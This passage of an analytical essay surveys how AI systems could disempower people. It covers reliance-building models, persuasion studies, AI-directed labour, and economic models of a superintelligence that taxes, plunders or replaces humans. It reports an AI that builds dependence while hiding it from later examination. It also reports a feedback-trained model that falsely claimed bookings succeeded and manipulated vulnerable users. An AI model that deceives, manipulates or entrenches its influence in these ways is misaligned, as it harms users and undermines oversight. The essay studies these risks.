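Later messages bring a smaller gain because reliance has less room to grow. At reliance ε the gain is 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to 0.1, the amount lost by sending the message, when ε is about 0.47. Reliance takes 64 rounds to reach that level from zero. From then on, the AI always sends its best answers and keeps the influence it has gained. The value the person can guarantee per round has fallen from 1 to about 0.53. Someone who first examined the AI in round 65 would see no reliance-building messages.

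The result depends heavily on how much the AI values later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.90, all later rounds together count for only 9 present ones, so the return is 0.09 and the AI never starts. With 0.99, it continues until ε is about 0.90. If reliance faded by 5% a round, the investment would not be worthwhile at 0.95 either.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls his equation a deliberate caricature. The driver in the model either obeys a suggestion or acts as if he had not heard it. A real driver might infer from "turn left here" that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route he prefers. People who use advice to make their own plans can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, and perhaps more.

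Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats people's wants as fixed, although a long relationship with an adviser may change them. It also assumes that people could always manage as well without the adviser as they did before, although people lose skills they do not use.

The equation also has no term for bad experiences. If the assistant sent a driver down a flooded road, the driver would presumably trust its next suggestion less, but in the model only the constant δ reduces reliance.

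### How reliance responds to experience

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how bad experiences with an AI assistant affect whether people follow its advice. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the consistently right assistants 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistants persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right ones.

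Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of error, whereas in Oberman's example it builds up from zero. An AI may therefore need far fewer than 64 rounds to gain influence, but it may also lose that influence quickly if people can check its advice.

Five short conversations are weak evidence of what a year of daily use would do. *Tailored to you* (2026) surveyed people daily and found that sustained exposure did more than personalisation to make an AI seem competent, useful and close. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) split 1,364 people between a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), other versions, and no AI for three weeks. People were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with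 a neutral one. The effect was small, and it appeared early and persisted without growing from week to week.

Oberman's assumption that reliance-building messages immediately reduce approval looks doubtful. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. If flattery immediately increases approval, the loss c is zero or negative. Oberman notes that patience plays no role once this loss disappears, so even an AI trained only to please its user today would build reliance.

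### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model simulated the users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

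Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the reservation software failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered the problematic conversations out of the training data, it learned a subtler tactic of talking users out of the trip. In one case it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

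In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their damaging habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

These results show that training a model on approval alone can make it manipulative, but they do not show the long investment that Oberman describes. The main experiments rewarded the model over conversations of only one or two steps. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The users were simulated, and some were designed to reward bad advice. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users in the real world would be enough for a model to learn manipulation.

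### Persuasion in conversation

Oberman's model covers how often people do as an AI suggests. An AI could also change what people believe, so that they choose the desired action themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on changing beliefs, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

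The average effect was 9.4 points. For a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions, the researchers estimate 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. The most persuasive models filled their messages with claims of fact, about 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

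*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised more than three times as much extra money as the fundraisers. Its advantage came from writing more, and faster, than people can. An AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as a person did no better than debaters who had been coached.

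But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. These results count against the idea that one conversation could turn somebody into a lasting instrument of an AI's goal. They are less reassuring about an assistant that people consult every day, since it could renew its influence before it faded. Both studies mention that few people outside a paid experiment may want a long political discussion with a machine, but everyday assistants would avoid this practical limit.

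### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to read and grade the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human grader's.

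The study looks for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and grades each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, in a mild case the user seeks input on minor decisions but keeps authority. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over some significant decisions. The table gives the severe level, along with cases where the transcript showed that the harm had happened.

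| What the AI could distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

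These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

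Some users asked Claude for complete messages to send to a partner, sent them word for word, and came back for the next one. A few later wrote that "it wasn't me". In most of the risky conversations, though, users asked for validation, a verdict or a script, and Claude supplied it. This is evidence that people will hand over decisions to an AI, but not that Claude was steering them towards a goal of its own.

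Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because those users did not know it was false. Risky exchanges became more common over the year, though the researchers cannot say whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

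A company that trained its assistant directly on such ratings would therefore risk rewarding disempowerment. Companies usually train instead on scores from a separate model that predicts which response people would prefer. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting responses by its scores made little difference to how many were disempowering.

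### People who feel more capable

Many regular chatbot users say they feel more able to shape their own lives, rather than disempowered. This was the most common report in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. It drew on video diaries and interviews of about two hours at participants' homes or workplaces. A father in Singapore, for example, had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. With a chatbot's help, he learned enough to judge whether the clinicians were any good, and he no longer felt that things were out of his control.

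This sense of capability kept people using chatbots despite serious mistakes. One American business owner used a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. This need not contradict the finding of Jones and colleagues that people rely less on an assistant once they see its errors, because people can keep using an assistant without believing everything it tells them. After a chatbot gave a medical student a false investment figure, the student said that "it isn't supposed to be reliable".

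People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains from chatbots and used them for the most sensitive matters. People with little confidence in their own judgement deferred to them more. One woman repeatedly revised her work emails with ChatGPT, then blamed herself for the wasted time.

Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. Google funded the study, which interviewed a small sample of enthusiastic users. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to treat all reliance as a loss. Oberman's measure compares what the father in Singapore can guarantee with what he could have achieved alone. Because it assumes the worst possible messages, it can never show that the chatbot made him better off, so Oberman has to count any real help separately, as an offset to the loss. People who would manage badly alone risk less by relying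 on an adviser and can gain more from it.

### Telling help from steering

People often rate both help and steering highly, so their ratings cannot distinguish the two. Checking an adviser's accuracy is not enough either, because an adviser with a goal of its own may have little need to lie when it can choose which true things to mention. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, telling a model to use made-up facts led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate.

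Sharma and colleagues propose that an exchange disempowers people if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Neither deference nor the loss of a skill is enough by itself. On their view, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost any power that matters. Oberman's driver is in almost the same position, but Oberman counts his situation as a loss. They disagree because Sharma and colleagues look at how things turn out, while Oberman looks at what the driver could do if the adviser turned against him.

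Judging a route planner by its results seems reasonable, because the worst case is usually a late parcel. If millions of people consulted a superintelligence about their work, health and votes, the worst case would be far more serious, and good results so far would be weak evidence that depending on it was safe. Oberman's standard fits that situation better than judging by results.

One practical test of AI advice is whether people can find out if it was good. A driver knows by the end of the day whether a route was quick, but someone who leaves a partner on an AI's advice never learns what would have happened otherwise. Relationships are also the area where Sharma and colleagues found the most risk. A superintelligence would be most useful on the questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves.

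Another approach is to ask why the AI gave the advice. An assistant that mentions bad weather in New York is being helpful if it would have done so anyway. It is steering the user if it mentioned the weather only because the booking had failed and a disappointed user would give a poor rating. This test applies Everitt and colleagues' idea of an instrumental control incentive to a single piece of advice. The user can't tell the difference without knowing that the booking failed, but a developer can rerun the conversation with the booking software working and see whether the assistant still mentions the weather. Reading the AI's stated reasons is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

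## Human labour directed by AI, and how long it would be needed

A very capable AI with few robots would still need people to do physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how it might use them in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow once AI can do people's thinking for them. They expect AI to master office work before manual work, because office work leaves more records to learn from and meets fewer real-world obstacles. For a while, people would do manual work that AI had planned.

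Workers would wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, so that AI could follow what each was doing and give instructions as they worked. A parcel driver on his first day would hear which box to take, how to lift it and which entrance to use. Recordings from the sensors would also help the AI redesign depots and coordinate large projects among people who never meet. In Oberman's terms, the share of the driver's behaviour that follows advice would be close to 1 during working hours.

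Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction would raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers whose thinking no longer has a market move to manual work |

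The product is 12, which they round to about 10, and they stress that every factor is uncertain. The last factor fits a rich country better than the whole world, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Some of the gap between firms presumably comes from better machinery, which spoken instructions cannot supply.

The researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate may be far too low, because it treats differences between workers as modest and evenly spread, like differences in height. If a few workers are many times better than the average, bringing everyone up to their level would much more than double output. He added that many measures of productivity would miss such people. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on differences in performance, replied that studies usually find an even spread, and that very lopsided ones appear mainly in elite intellectual jobs.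 For work like parcel delivery, Todd's answer seems better, since no driver can carry ten times as many boxes upstairs as the average driver.

### How soon robots could take over

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so growth beyond this point would require robots. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if plentiful AI ran the machines.

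One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate, machinery devoted to making more machinery might double in two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

The other starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly would lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human planners and engineers would bring it back to about one year. The same appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, so one year is best read as the fast end of the range.

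These figures give a rough estimate of how long human physical labour would be needed. Manufacturers have so far built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each robot did the work of six people, replacing a billion workers would take about 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. But robots should become cheaper to make with experience, and Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. If it halved after every three, the 11 doublings would take about five and a half years, or about 16 years if the first doubling took three years instead of one.

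Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar growth rate from official statistics. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures on each industry's equipment and buildings. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by putting its output back into production. With robots in place of workers, he calculates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

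Today's economy cannot grow like that because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers would have a reason to reinvest far more. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

He estimates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks. This is shorter than five months almost entirely because he assumes a robot costs only $30,000. Neither figure is a doubling time, because a robot's earnings alone do not create a factory to build the next one.

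Binder expects a slower start than these rates suggest. Machine tools are scarce, and total production would take several years to double, though robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Until then, investors would compete for construction workers and idle factories would reopen, so the people moving into factory work might outnumber today's factory workers. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people they displaced could move to the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. People would then work almost entirely on the tasks machines couldn't do, in a process that machines planned and mostly carried out.

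Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, either of which would probably shorten the period. Regulation could lengthen it, though he doubts that any country could hold out for long while its neighbours grew rich. On these estimates, AI-directed labour would last between a few years and a couple of decades. That could be most of a person's working life, though it is a short time for a system that plans over centuries.

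### Software managers and AI employers today

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that does some of a manager's job. Managers reported that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

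The figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It covers 15 uses, including drawing up a shift schedule, and the software need not involve AI. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) also reports a much lower figure for workplaces where algorithms or AI make decisions that affect employees' working lives. Still, the OECD's policy brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. In the European countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% used it to evaluate them. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), highlights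 the finding that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations.

Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's reasoning. This is close to Wiener's missing return path, since a driver cannot get a decision changed if his manager does not know who made it or why. However, almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives about the software, and managers mostly thought it improved their own decisions.

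AI systems have also begun to hire people. The website RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. AI agents can use it to pay people for errands such as making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's count. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

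Having a profile on RentAHuman does not guarantee work, however. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried the site in its second week and earned nothing. On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company lists data collection for AI and robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat among its live projects, and predicts that AI will create more human work. JURIST notes that the agents that do the hiring usually act for a company or a software developer, so in most cases a person has still chosen the goal.

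Andon Labs, a safety start-up, has put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

In August 2026 Luna, an AI agent managing a shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but lost track of it until someone told it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a warning, and that people reviewed the dismissal before it went ahead. During the experiment the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, which Andon Labs'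 chief executive blamed on lenient management and poor business sense.

According to an Andon Labs account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers Mona's stranger purchases.

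The baristas are far from being instruments. They can tell the agent that it is wrong, laugh at it in public and appeal to a human employer, and Andon Labs can end the experiment. But these protections depend partly on the agent's incompetence. A competent agent would need much less correction from its staff, and its owners would have less reason to review its decisions.

### Why an AI might tax people instead of plundering them

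A superintelligence that nobody could overrule might still treat its workers well if mistreating them reduced its output. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the old idea from political economy that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory has reason to leave his subjects something to live and work with. Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips.

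He begins with an AI that governments can punish, then removes people's protections one at a time. If punishment is impossible, people may still be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. In the case closest to a single dominant superintelligence, they can neither punish it nor leave. The AI can then buy the zinc, seize all of it, or tax it by taking part of it and giving nothing in return. It never buys the zinc, because it gains more by taxing.

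The choice between taxing and plundering depends on four numbers.

- **S** is what the AI gets in the year it plunders.
- **T** is what it gets each year by taxing, if it leaves people enough to make further work worth their while.
- **s** is what it gets in each year after plundering, when people have little reason to produce much.
- **δ** is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next year. (Oberman used the same letter for the rate at which reliance fades.)

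Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, and T larger than s. Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets immediately by plundering. The left-hand side is what it loses each year afterwards by ruining its subjects, discounted because the loss begins a year later.

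Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI can seize all 100, or tax 60 and leave 40. After a seizure, it gets only 10 a year. With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 40, so taxing is at least as good as seizing if the discount factor is about 0.44 or higher. An AI with a discount factor of 0.44 would be very impatient by human standards, because it would value a tonne next year at less than half a tonne today. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 600 tonnes in present value and seizing only 190.

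Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would therefore rule as a "rational autocrat", and might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, since people who trusted it would produce more. He applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, health care and schooling to the extent that these raised their long-run output. Such people would be wholly instruments, because the AI would treat them well only to keep them productive.

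Even an AI that could last a very long time might not be patient. If it expected its makers to switch it off next month, or a rival to take its territory, it would have good reason to seize what it could now. Patience also has the opposite effect here from its effect in Oberman's model, where it made an AI more willing to invest in making people dependent.

### When machines can replace the taxpayers

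In Thompson's model, output falls after a plunder because nobody else can produce the zinc. The following extension, which is not Thompson's, drops that assumption. Let s be what the AI earns each year once machines have taken over people's mines and farmland.

If s = 70, the condition becomes 30δ ≥ 40, which can never hold because it would require a discount factor above 1.3. At δ = 0.9, taxing is still worth 600 tonnes, but plundering and replacing people is now worth 730. A more patient AI now has more reason to replace people, because it gives more weight to the extra 10 tonnes a year that come later. In general, patience can make taxing better only if T is greater than s. Thompson assumed this from the start, which is reasonable for human rulers because they have never been able to manufacture replacement subjects.

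The result therefore depends on people producing more than their replacements after subtracting what each consumes. People produce 100 tonnes and keep 40, which leaves 60 for the AI. Machines that produced only 75 tonnes and used 5 for upkeep would leave it 70. The machines would replace people despite producing less, because they would also consume less.

Machines take time to build, so s would start low and rise. An AI that understood this would tax people while it built their replacements, and stop once the machines yielded more than the people did. That could happen within a few years or a couple of decades, based on Davidson and Hadshar's or Binder's figures. Good treatment during this period would be weak evidence of how the AI would treat people afterwards, because an AI that planned to replace its workers would have the same reason to keep them productive as one that planned to rule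 them for ever.

Thompson's most pessimistic case has a similar weakness. In this case, an AI deals with people only once and could take anything they had made. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if β ≥ I/E, where β is the discount factor for the wait, E is the value to it of trading and I is what it can get without human help. With E = 60 and I = 30, a β of 0.5 is enough. But machines would raise I, and once it exceeded 60, the AI would do better to ignore people, even if they threatened to stop work.

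Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing people have. He points out that it would have little reason to steal, and that the main danger would be side effects such as pollution. People might then pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, because a bribe must be something the AI wants.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to think that people would remain useful to a machine that outdid them at everything. Thompson relies on it in a footnote to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc mined by people. Under this principle, trade depends on what each party gives up to do a job. An AI that mined zinc would use computing power that it might otherwise spend on interstellar engineering, while people would give up something less valuable.

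Parcel delivery illustrates the principle. Suppose a machine delivers 40 parcels an hour and a driver delivers 10, and machines are so scarce that an hour of machine time is worth $20 in a chip factory. Each hour the driver works frees a quarter of an hour of machine time, worth $5. The AI therefore gains by hiring him at any wage below $5 an hour, even though the machine is four times as fast.

Now suppose that the AI can build and run as many machines as it wants for 80 cents an hour each. The driver's hour saves it 20 cents. Comparative advantage still holds, because a deal at 15 cents would benefit both sides if the driver had nothing better to do and lived on something else. Ricardo's principle guarantees a gain from trade, but a person's share of that gain may be too small to live on. If food, water and housing cost the driver $1 for every hour he works, he cannot live on his wage.

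People and AI may also compete for the same resources. The land that grows the driver's food could hold solar panels, and the water he drinks could cool a data centre. If he owns the land and the AI respects property, he can rent it out and live well without working. If the AI decides how to use the land, it will compare the 20 cents an hour that he saves it with what the panels would earn. Owners once made the same comparison about working horses. Binder recalls that horses ploughed fields and carried cavalry until the engine made them surplus, which makes Butler's comparison of people with horses bleaker.

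Comparative advantage is therefore a good argument that human labour will be needed while machines are scarce. How long the argument holds after that depends on how far the price of a machine's work falls.

### The wage that computing power would set

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models where wages would settle in the long run in an ordinary market economy where no AI has goals of its own. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. For physical work, he counts the energy needed to run machinery as part of the computing power.

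He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay fixed. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

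This seems to contradict Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which might suggest that people and machines should each specialise. Restrepo explains that if people alone did some of the essential jobs, output from those jobs would stay fixed while output from the machines' jobs grew, and the human jobs would hold back the rest of the economy. It would then be worthwhile to use machines for those jobs too. He adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. A country much larger than its trading partner can produce both goods and set their relative price.

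The long-run wage of a worker who competes with AI is

W = A × CEU

CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the computing power needed to reproduce the worker's labour in the most demanding job he can do. A is the value that one more unit of computing power adds to the economy. If copying a driver's work would take computing power worth $6 an hour in other uses, his wage tends towards $6. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than this limit, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

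Wages do not fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. Restrepo shows that labour's share of total income tends to zero. This has political as well as economic consequences. He illustrates the scale with estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ computations a second, and that humanity's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴.

Comparisons with the human brain suggest that computing power is still scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second in 2025, which would match 10,000 to a million brains. Capacity would have to double another 13 to 20 times to match eight billion. These comparisons are crude, and AI already does some intellectual work with far less computing power than they imply, so the estimates are a better guide to physical skills than to office skills.

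Total wages are also higher in Restrepo's economy than before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they work as people do now and produce as much as before AGI. If wages outside were lower, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Restrepo says the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people own these resources and would collect the income from them.

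That reassurance depends on property rights, which a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason of its own to respect. The limit on wages does not depend on them in the same way, because a worker saves whoever controls the computers only what it would cost to do the work by machine.

The transition to this end point could be gradual or abrupt. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, each advance can suddenly cut some people's wages. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that wages first rise with automation and then fall as it nears completion. This pattern agrees with Binder's expectation of an early rush into factories, and it means that rising demand for human labour would be poor evidence that people will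 stay useful.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* offers the best case for a longer period. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, often take enormous computing power, while mathematics takes relatively little. If essential physical jobs need enough computing power, people could go on doing them for a very long time, and forever if its supply hits a ceiling. Accountants would lose their jobs long before drivers who carry boxes upstairs. Binder disagrees, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job must already handle spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that robots running on current models can fold laundry and assemble boxes. That makes a permanent need for human labour unlikely, though some awkward jobs could outlast the rest by years.

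Restrepo ends by remarking that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". People would then no longer be useful even as instruments, and their fate would depend on whether anyone had another reason to keep them.

### Whether people would be kept

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that an AI with alien goals would not keep people around. Their page *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the common hope that an AI will value something people happen to provide. For instance, Elon Musk's company xAI has suggested that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would find people interesting enough to preserve.

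Soares and Yudkowsky test this hope by imagining an AI that values symmetry. People are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but their atoms could make more symmetrical objects, and factories without people could make more wheels. Even if only human bodies met the AI's idea of symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer new people, and store them using as few resources as possible. People alive today would be an inefficient source of symmetry because they want to move about and run their own lives.

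They compare this with egg farming. Farmers keep hens because they have no better way to make eggs, but they breed them to lay faster and house them in miserable conditions to save money. The comparison seems to weaken Thompson's argument about slavery, which is that an AI's self-interest would protect its human property against "gratuitous cruelty". Most of the suffering on egg farms comes from keeping costs low, so it isn't gratuitous. A patient owner provides whatever raises output, but freedom and comfort don't raise many kinds of output.

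The comparison also applies to the goals for which people are hardest to replace. An AI whose goal was to obtain expressions of human approval would need beings that count as human, but not the existing population. It might instead breed people who were easy to please and took few resources to house.

A companion page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, considers whether people might be worth keeping as partners or advisers. In chess, a person and a computer together play better than a person alone but worse than the computer alone. Doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed more than people do and used less energy. The chess and diagnosis examples show that people can become a hindrance once machines are far enough ahead. Both tasks need only thought, so they are weaker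 evidence about the years when an AI still needs people for physical work. The two pages mostly cover the period after that.

Vladimir Nesov also believes that mature superintelligent systems would have no use for people, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* draws a milder conclusion. Hens suffer because farmers extract something from them, and an AI that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to make their lives worse. Nesov notes that wild species tend to die out when preserving them is difficult or takes a lot of resources, whereas a superintelligence could preserve humanity with a tiny share of what it had. He puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. People might live very well on their small share, limited only by its size, but never have any say over the rest.

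In the terms used earlier, people in Nesov's scenario are kept but not used. His argument also depends on a premise he states explicitly, that the AI cares about humanity slightly, enough not to let people die out when saving them would take almost no resources. He thinks training on human writing might produce that much concern. He suggests that most people would not want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to perish if they could save it safely and with very little effort.

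One reader of his essay thought the balance too delicate to last, because an AI that cared a little less would let people die out, and one that cared a little more would share power with them. Another borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with collectors, and leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would use up a tiny share of its energy, comparable to a few dollars of a billionaire's wealth. Yet billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who could use them. Nesov answered that no billionaire could fund every good cause, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case that an AI could easily provide for. Human history gives both sides some support, since people have created nature reserves but have also let species disappear because saving them was inconvenient.

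Soares and Yudkowsky write that an AI would have to care about people "at least a little" to keep them alive and well, and they do not dispute that this would be enough. They disagree with Nesov about how likely an AI is to care. The economics of labour cannot settle that question, because human labour would be worth little by then.

Timing is a more immediate problem for Nesov's argument. An AI would give up the least by sparing people once it had the resources of many stars, and the most at the beginning, when nearly everything it owned was on Earth and each year's delay in building factories there slowed all its later growth. Estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar imply that robots would be making human workers unnecessary during this same early period. Nesov accepts that an AI would have to form the intention to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve.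 He also concedes that a superintelligence unwilling enough to give up resources could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He counts that as preserving the future of humanity, though it would not save anyone who had worked for the AI.

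## Losing influence when no single AI is in charge

People could lose influence over the economy even if no superintelligence ever seizes power. Suppose a parcel company buys an AI system to plan its routes, then others to set prices, answer complaints and choose whom to hire. Each does what the company asks. The company's rivals, its bank and the tax office buy similar systems. Twenty years later, very little in the economy depends on what any person does or thinks, although nobody chose this and no AI planned it.

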